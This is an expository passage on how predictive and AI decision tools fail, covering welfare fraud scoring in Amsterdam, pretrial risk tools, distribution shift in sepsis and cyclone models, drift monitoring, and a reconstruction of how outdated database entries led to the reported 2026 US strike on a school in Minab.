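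These figures do not apply directly to every welfare or court tool. Contestants predicted outcomes six years ahead, whereas many social-service tools predict outcomes weeks or months ahead. Agencies also often have records on far more people, but those records usually contain less about each person than this survey did. Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same period, so their results do not reflect the changes over time that would affect a tool in use. They did not test newer kinds of model that may do better.

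A model with a low R² can still rank people usefully. Suppose that landlords will evict 100 of 1,000 families, and that a model picks out 200 families, 50 of whom will be evicted. The model's R² is only 0.06, but the families it picks face four times the risk of the other 800. A charity with money to help 200 families would reach 50 of those facing eviction by using this list, compared with about 20 by choosing at random. A landlord who used the same list to refuse tenants would turn away 150 families who would not have been evicted.

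### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Wang and colleagues give a nine-premise argument against most high-stakes decisions made by "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but traffic forecasts and software that applies a written welfare rule do not.

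1. Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. A system that exercises power over people must at least meet the goals that justify it.
2. A good prediction does not identify a good action. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and extra tutoring will not change that.
3. The recorded target usually differs from what the decision-maker cares about, as with arrests and crimes.
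4. The training data rarely match the people the tool will assess. Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, another US pretrial tool, have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
5. Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. People with little or no legal expertise matched COMPAS's accuracy, and a simple model with two inputs came close to COMPAS, which had access to 137.
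6. Technical fixes cannot make errors fair in every sense. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated but imperfect model cannot give both the same rate of false alarms.
7. A fair appeals process needs explanations and staff, which cost much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
8. People change their behaviour in response. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed when they were young, which weakened the incentive to look after them.
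9. These problems come from the basic steps of building such a model, so new systems will have them too.

Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use such a system should have to show that it avoids these problems, instead of leaving critics to prove harm each time. They allow for exceptions. They see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday, but they expect more justification when the stakes are higher or people have no other option.

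Much of the argument depends on the ninth premise, which has the least direct support. To test it, the researchers checked eight widely used or important tools for all seven problems and found some evidence in all 56 combinations. By their own grading, however, the evidence in 34 of these was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to company secrecy and a lack of research. They also chose the tools for their importance rather than at random. The second and third premises are stronger because they would hold even if predictions were perfect. The whole argument is weaker when a person considers the score alongside other factors, which is how decision support is meant to work.

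### Human judgement as the comparison

Defenders of these tools can accept that people's futures are hard to predict and still prefer a model, because the alternative is often a person making the same prediction less well. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant also has to predict what the defendant will do.

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical prediction since Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgements of health or behaviour with a formula or other fixed procedure. The procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Many of the others found little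 difference. Much of this evidence concerns simple formulas, so it supports consistent rules more clearly than complex AI.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a predictive model with judges in New York City, who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. State law required the judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. The researchers trained the model on records from about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that following its ranking could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

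A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so the researchers lacked outcome data for jailed defendants, just as a bank does for applicants it refuses. They partly addressed this by using differences between judges. Cases were assigned more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour the courts had recorded, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. The algorithm's choices prevented more missed appearances than the stricter judges' extra detentions did.

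This is good evidence against the assumption that experienced people predict better, but it answers only part of the case against these tools. It comes from a simulation in which the algorithm's decision was always final, whereas real judges can ignore advice. Judges may also consider things the model leaves out, such as how jail would affect a defendant's family. Wang and colleagues would add that a court could help people turn up instead of predicting who won't, an option left out of a comparison between two ways of choosing whom to jail. They also point out that, on a range of tasks, formulas simple enough to work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. A fair comparison would therefore include current practice, a simple formula and help with getting to court.

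### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam made part of such a comparison. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and results from its use. Their account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and the technical analysis is in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports).

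Caseworkers normally decided which applications to pass to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that the model would flag fewer people and find more real problems, saving €2.4 million a year. The model would only advise employees. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

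The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The training data had two weaknesses. The label "investigation-worthy" depended partly on each investigator's opinion, and more than half of the cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

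The first version was biased against applicants without Dutch citizenship on most measures, but not on all of them.

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

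The last row shows the opposite pattern because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data, and 60% of the non-Dutch ones, counted as worth investigating. This is the conflict described in the sixth premise above, so the city had to choose between the measures. It chose the one in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

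To correct the bias, the city gave more weight in training to past applicants with Western nationalities who had needed investigation and to those with non-Western nationalities who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. On past applications, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. However, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

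In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August, but the dates in the city's register are April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, probably because problem cases were so common in the training data. Raising it would, in their view, have fixed the excess of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

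Chance may have played a part. If, to use invented counts, the model had wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, the gap would be 22%. With equal numbers of male and female applicants and no real bias, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur almost one time in five. This example shows why a few months of data could not establish whether the model was biased. Staff wanted about another year to test and refine it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that a model with such bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

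This case gives some support to both sides. The critics had predicted problems with the labels, the training data and competing definitions of fairness, and the city ran into all of them despite unusually careful work. But their argument that the future is unpredictable applies less well here, because any serious error is already in the application when it arrives. Prediction was difficult because the city knew whether there was an error only for people it had already chosen to investigate.

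The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were also biased against women and Dutch applicants, as the model was in the pilot. Stopping the pilot returned applicants to those caseworkers, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its staff's biases. Bias alone therefore gave little reason to prefer the caseworkers. The stronger reason for stopping was that the model also led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably, so it failed even by the standard its defenders prefer.

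Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a tool might be no more accurate, but the people it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

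## Cases that differ from the training data

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on investigations in which problem cases were probably far more common than among the applications the model later assessed. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the cases a tool is trained on and the cases it is used on. The term also covers a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Distribution shift can make a tool fail, usually without any error message, even if its target is sensible and its task is predictable.

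### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for a case's inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and Y for its outcome. P(X,Y), the probability of meeting a given combination of the two, has two parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

A risk model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y for a case with inputs X. P(X) is how common each kind of case is. In *dashi*, a description of software for finding shifts in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) distinguish three pure forms of shift.

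The first kind of difference is covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose a hospital opens a ward for the elderly, and the share of its patients who are over 80 rises from 10% to 40%. An 85-year-old with a given pulse and temperature is as likely to have sepsis as before. A model that was accurate for every kind of patient would therefore still be accurate, but this model was trained on few patients over 80. If it misses half the sepsis cases among them, it will now miss such cases about four times as often.

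In a base-rate shift, also called prior or label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but neither ill nor well patients look any different from before. Sepsis might become rarer after a bad winter for infections. The table shows the earlier example of a tool with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity when the share of ill patients falls from 3% to 1%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 3% ill | 1% ill |
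|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 18 of 30 | 6 of 10 |
| Well patients flagged | 97 of 970 | 99 of 990 |
| All alerts | 115 | 105 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 15.7% | 5.7% |

The ward receives almost as many alerts as before, but staff now have to check between 17 and 18 patients to find one who is ill, compared with six or seven. The AUROC stays the same, because it does not depend on the base rate. The predicted probabilities, however, are now too high. By Bayes' rule,

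odds of illness given X = base odds × P(X|ill) ÷ P(X|well)

and only the base odds have changed, from 3:97 to 1:99, or to about a third of what they were. A patient to whom the model gives a 12% risk really has a risk of about 4%. A hospital that knows its new base rate can correct this with arithmetic and does not need a new model.

Something close to a pure base-rate shift occurred when Covid-19 reached the University of Michigan's hospital, which used Epic's deterioration index to predict whether a patient would die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), the outcome occurred in 20.6% of 607 Covid-19 patients and 4.2% of 21,740 others, but the index's AUROC was 0.80 in both groups. In a separate study of 500 Covid-19 patients, however, its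 AUROC was only 0.63.

The third form, concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same inputs no longer mean the same thing. In 2015 US hospitals moved from one set of medical codes, ICD-9, to a larger one, ICD-10. *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (Marteau, Hornback and colleagues, 2025) examined the procedure codes in the records of Shriners Children's, a group of more than 20 hospitals. Only about half of the ICD-9 codes shared a common translation with any ICD-10 code. A model might have learned from older records that a patient without a certain code had never had heart surgery. After the switch nobody has that code, so its absence no longer indicates whether the patient has had heart surgery. The mix of inputs also changes here, and most real shifts combine the pure forms in this way.

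The same input can also mean different things in different wards of one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), 95.1% of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% were in intensive care. Creatinine and white blood cell counts, which doctors routinely use to identify sepsis, did not distinguish septic from non-septic patients in some services. Only lactate was significantly associated with sepsis in all nine services. Smaller samples may explain some of this variation, since an association is harder to establish with fewer patients. Machine learning models held up better across the services than scores with fixed rules, perhaps because they can use other inputs where one is uninformative.

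### Shortcuts

A shortcut is an input that is correlated with the outcome in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues drew attention to the problem in neural networks used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also identify which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in the others'.

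A hypothetical example shows how well a program can score by using a shortcut. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and that 300 patients at the first and 20 at the second have pneumonia. A program that ignores the lungs and detects only the first hospital's label in the corner of the image will flag 300 of the 320 pneumonia cases (94%) and leave 980 of the 1,680 other images (58%) unflagged. Its AUROC is therefore 0.76, which might look respectable. Within either hospital, the program gives every image the same result, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

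If the University of Michigan researchers are right that the first Epic sepsis model was detecting doctors' suspicions of sepsis, it too relied on a shortcut. The X-ray example suggests one check for shortcuts: calculating performance separately for each hospital, ward or scanner type instead of pooling the data. Another check is to remove the suspected input and measure how far performance falls. Kamran and colleagues' test of the Epic model was similar.

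### Groups hidden by the average

A tool can perform well on average and still fail for one group. In an early example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed in 2020 that a program for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did much worse on untreated patients, the ones who needed to be diagnosed, than on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment.

Patel and colleagues' review includes a more recent case, Epic's model for predicting unplanned hospital readmission. At three Duke hospitals in North Carolina, the model had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.76 for inpatients in general. In another Duke study of 467 patients sent home on intravenous antibiotics, its AUROC was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.58), about the same as chance. The review lists the narrow choice of patients as a source of bias. It does bias an estimate of the model's overall performance, but for a doctor who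 runs the antibiotics clinic, the result for these patients is the only relevant one. A group of 467 would be 0.4% of the 112,409 patients in the general study, so even complete failure within it would barely change the overall result.

Armed forces face the same difficulty with weather and terrain. The best-known accuracy figures for Maven's object recognition come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Military Times gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, so Maven's 30% cannot be fairly compared with the analysts' 84%.

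Maven's average accuracy of 60% depends on how many of the test images came from bad conditions. If a fifth of them did, and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 67.5% of the others right. In a season when half the images came from bad conditions, the same software would average about 49%. A commander therefore needs the accuracy figure for today's weather, and an average over last year's tests is a poor guide to it.

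These numbers are at least two years old and give little information about the current system. More recent official statements are about how widely it is used. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### A controlled test with tropical cyclones

Proving that missing training data caused a failure is usually hard, because one hospital or battlefield differs from another in many ways at once. Weather researchers can test this with a controlled experiment. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, on records from 1979 to 2015 with different storms removed each time.

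The researchers used five training sets. The first was complete. The second left out every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, since stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. This removed a quarter of the data, so the third set left out a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones. The last two each left out the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five versions of the model on each set, starting from different random values, and tested them on the 20 strongest cyclones of 2018 to 2023, all of roughly Category 5.

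The versions whose training data included strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. Removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference. The versions trained without strong cyclones failed. They forecast that Hurricane Lee in 2023 would weaken and then slowly recover, and none of their 255 forecasts showed the pressure dropping below 980 hectopascals within five days. A forecaster would have seen a real Category 5 hurricane predicted as a moderate Category 3. When the researchers started the forecasts from a storm that was already very strong, the model weakened it towards the range in its training data.

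The usual performance figures would not have revealed this. The versions trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and they were similar at forecasting the paths of the strongest storms. Sun and colleagues point out that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The models did generalise between oceans. Versions trained without strong storms in one basin forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and many of their forecasts reached Category 5 pressures. In the Western Pacific, they matched the fully trained model on three of 13 storms. However, training on mid-latitude storms, which can have equally low pressure, did not help the models forecast tropical ones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones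 draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The model needed past cases driven by the same process, and their location mattered less. For the same reason, a hospital assessing whether a tool will transfer might learn more from how its patients become ill than from comparing their average age.

FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues expect other models to share its weakness but have not tested this. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, the best of these models, FGN, gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went than the European weather centre's physics-based system did. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, tended to underestimate peak winds,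 and the physics-based system's estimates were closer. This may be partly because the main training dataset understates the strongest winds, although the bias remained after developers trained both models further on operational weather data. The newer models are therefore better at predicting a storm's path than its wind strength, and an evacuation plan depends on both. Their training data also contained strong cyclones, so these results do not show whether they could forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

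### Sepsis models in new hospitals

The evidence from hospitals is less tidy but large in scale. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to many others. It reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, based on tests at three sites. Researchers later measured the model's performance on more than 800,000 hospital stays at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital.

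| Hospital | Stays | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

Epic's sepsis model performed below the range Epic gave at every hospital studied, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several health conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in patients who are already very ill, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. This is a problem for buyers because hospitals with many septic patients have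 the most reason to want a warning system.

A higher base rate alone cannot explain the pattern because it would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the patients must also have differed in other ways. A cancer patient on chemotherapy, for example, may have abnormal blood counts without any infection, which would make well and septic patients look more alike. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of traits that tend to occur together. The link with sepsis rates comes largely from hospitals A and B and is weak among the other seven. Wong and colleagues also found considerable variation between institutions for the second Epic model.

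Duke's Sepsis Watch generalized much better to other hospitals. Its developers trained it at Duke University Hospital on records from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, even though the visits took place in another state, at least four years after those in the training data, and during a pandemic. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also reports figures closer to what staff would experience.

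| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity if 20% of alerts are correct | Share of alerts correct if sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 0.919 | 76.2% | 23.9% |
| Barberton hospital | 0.906 | 70.9% | 23.1% |
| Green (standalone) | 0.960 | 27.0% | 16.3% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 0.928 | 61.2% | 20.1% |

Green has the highest AUROC but the worst figures in both of the other columns. If its managers wanted one alert in five to be correct, the alerts would miss almost three quarters of its sepsis cases. A lower base rate may explain this, because a standalone department probably sees more minor complaints. Having many clearly healthy patients makes ranking easier, which raises the AUROC, but those patients also add false alarms. For a nurse who answers the alerts, the four AUROCs would be misleading because they make performance look uniform.

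Sepsis Watch also had an easier test than the first Epic model, so the gap between their results does not show which is better. It scored emergency patients, whose conditions range from trivial to fatal, whereas the nine-hospital study covered patients ill enough to be admitted. The test also used Sepsis Watch's own definition of sepsis, which requires a doctor to have ordered a blood culture. Valan and colleagues did not run any other model on the same patients, but their study shows that a model from one hospital can rank patients well at others without retraining.

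Models do not always deteriorate with time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed predictions of kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals over several years. Average AUROCs were between 0.90 and 0.98 and changed little from year to year. Two features of the study make this result less reassuring. The researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the records hold the most information. At one hospital, the share of patients with kidney injury also rose from 14.6% in 2018 to 17.6% in 2021, a change that can worsen calibration without affecting the AUROC.

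### How software detects unfamiliar cases and drift

Software can check each new case for signs that a model may fail on it. It can measure how far the case lies from the nearest training cases, or run several separately trained models and flag the case when they disagree. The cyclone experiment shows how both methods can miss a failure. Many of its forecasts began a day before the storm became unusually strong, when the inputs were still within the range of the training data. For Hurricane Lee, all five versions trained without strong cyclones agreed on the wrong answer because the same examples were missing from their training data.

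A model's stated confidence is also a weak safeguard. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting model that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, with a stated confidence of 90%. According to Military Times, the general blamed the training data.

The other approach compares whole batches of cases, such as this month's patients with last year's, in order to detect drift, meaning shift that develops over time. Fernández-Narro and colleagues' software uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

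√(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

where D is a standard measure of how much one distribution diverges from another. With logarithms to base 2, identical distributions have a distance of 0 and distributions with no overlap have a distance of 1. If the share of patients over 75 rises from 20% to 40%, for example, the distance for that input is about 0.19. The software can plot each month as a point, so that a gradual drift appears as a line, a seasonal pattern as a loop and an abrupt change, such as a new coding system, as a jump. It can also pick out a hospital whose data differ from everyone else's. To keep the plots readable, it condenses many inputs into at most three dimensions, and some changes may get lost on the way.

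This comparison needs no outcomes, so it can run immediately. But it measures only P(X), which a concept shift can leave unchanged. Suppose that 20% of patients with certain readings used to die, and a new drug halves that rate. Patients still arrive with the same readings, so the distance is 0 and the monitor raises no alert, even though the model's predictions for this group are now twice the true risk. Conversely, an influx of older patients can set off the monitor even if the model predicts their risk accurately.

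An organisation has to compare predictions with outcomes to detect a change in meaning. Fernández-Narro and colleagues' software includes a second module for this purpose, which trains simple models on data from one period or hospital and tests them on the others. A drop in performance between two periods suggests that the relationship has changed, although the tool in use may not show the same drop. The organisation also has to wait for outcomes. A lender that predicts default within one year can't fully check its predictions for this January's loans until next January. Even then, some outcomes are missing, and the tool may have changed others.

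Users sometimes notice these failures quickly. When the US military first sent Maven's software to Somalia in 2017, special operators found it useless for identifying objects in drone footage and disconnected it, according to a Lawfare review of a book by Manson. The operators could compare the software's labels with the footage on the same screen. A doctor who receives a sepsis score has no comparable way to check it immediately, and may need to see months of patients before discovering that the scores no longer indicate the same risk.

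## Errors in the records a tool is given

A tool can also fail on a case much like those in its training data if the record of the case is wrong. Suppose a ward's sepsis model correctly gives low scores to patients with normal blood pressure. If a patient's last reading was normal but is six hours old, and the pressure has since collapsed, the score reflects the patient's condition six hours ago. Retraining the model would not help, and a drift monitor would miss the problem because the old reading looks like thousands of ordinary ones.

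Some entries were correct when someone made them but are now out of date. Other records lack a fact that is recorded elsewhere, such as an allergy that a doctor noted in a different clinic's system. Software can also join records wrongly, for instance by merging the files of two patients who share a name and a birthday.

Old records become a serious problem even when the world changes slowly. If 0.5% of the buildings in a database of military targets pass into civilian use each year, and nobody updates the database for seven years, about 3.4% of the entries will be wrong, or about 34 buildings on a list of 1,000.

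### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The investigating officer submitted the inquiry's report in April, but it remains unpublished. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which is also Bloomberg's reporting. Most of what follows therefore rests on anonymous sources, and the official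 findings could change this account.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. But in March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the US at fault, and that satellite images and verified videos supported this. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack. He later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes another Bloomberg report.

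Reported deaths range from more than 150 to nearly 200. Bloomberg's September account gives the lower figure, including at least 123 children. Its June account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gives the higher one, including an estimated 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, whereas Military Times reports at least 168 deaths in total. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. The news agency AFP could not reach the site to check the toll (*What we know about the strike on an Iran school*, 2026).

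### How the entry became wrong and stayed wrong

The school building was once inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military. According to Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Military Times, a wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images described in Bloomberg's September account show separate walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. The school also had its own website.

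According to Bloomberg's June account in the Los Angeles Times, in 2019 a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. The account also cites New York Times reporting that targeting officials were using images that had not been updated for seven years.

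The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter changes by hand. At least two systems that analysts use to comment on images have historically not been connected to it. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, called MIDB "unable to meet current needs", but its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Old entries were a known problem. Some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical targets there.

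They had far less time for Iran. The officials cited by Bloomberg say the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. If rechecking one target took two hours, rechecking 1,000 would take 50 people a 40-hour week. A command could do that if it started early, but not if it started a day or two before the attack.

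### What Maven did

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System merges more than 150 data inputs. According to Bloomberg's September account in the Los Angeles Times, the Minab site entered Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had previously needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims, but much of this took several minutes with Maven.

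None of these accounts identifies a fault in how Maven ranked the site. Centcom wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy early, and the database entry described a Revolutionary Guard facility. Military experts quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) said that staff would have removed the site from the list had they identified it as a school. The recommendation was therefore reasonable given the database entry, but disastrous because the site was a school.

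Accounts differ on the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Neither account describes what Claude did with the Minab entry.

People also reviewed the site. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review targets, and The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Several reviews offer strong protection only if the reviewers have different information. If five reviewers each independently missed one error in five, only about one error in 3,000 would get past all five. But if all five rely only on the same database entry, having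 more reviewers makes almost no difference.

*US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Two of the sources told CNN that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike. A general warning that many entries are old is much easier to disregard than a specific warning that a building now has a playground, which the 2019 remarks could have supplied.

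### Competing explanations

Semafor's sources blame human intelligence work. They told Albergotti that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have come from a list that people had compiled over decades. They said analysts either missed the changes in the images and public information about the school, or failed to add this information to the database. Officials quoted by The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Bloomberg later reported that one analyst did see changes, which supports the explanation that the database wasn't updated. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software built to make such checks, but Maven was in use and nobody has reported that it caught the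 error.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Rebecca Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. She accepts that bad data probably led to the strike, but regards preventing such errors as the Pentagon's job. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. From 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to work in teams on reducing such harm. Hegseth later dismantled most of these teams, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. Officials cited by Bloomberg say that no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site.

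Those reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether one would have raised doubts about the school. A commander could also order "target vetting", a check of the intelligence behind a target, including any new images and disagreements among analysts. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the opening day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Centcom vetted targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether it used this optional process.

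Bloomberg reported in September that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This resembles automation bias, except that these staff apparently trusted the absence of a warning rather than advice. The officials could not explain why staff expected this, and Bloomberg did not report how many did.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting "intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has an obvious interest in denying responsibility, but its denial is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a contract can make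 the military responsible for a check that the military's own staff believe the software performs.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Under all of them, the old entry was necessary for the error. They differ on why nobody caught it, and the following evidence would help decide which are correct.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
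| Intelligence staff failed to keep the entry correct | Reviewers had no warning about this site and no practical way to discover the change | Someone in the review saw newer images or a warning about this site |
| The targeting process was flawed | Reviewers with normal time and staffing reject similar outdated targets | They approve those targets too |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Messages or interviews show that they skipped checks they thought Maven made | They checked just as little when working without Maven |
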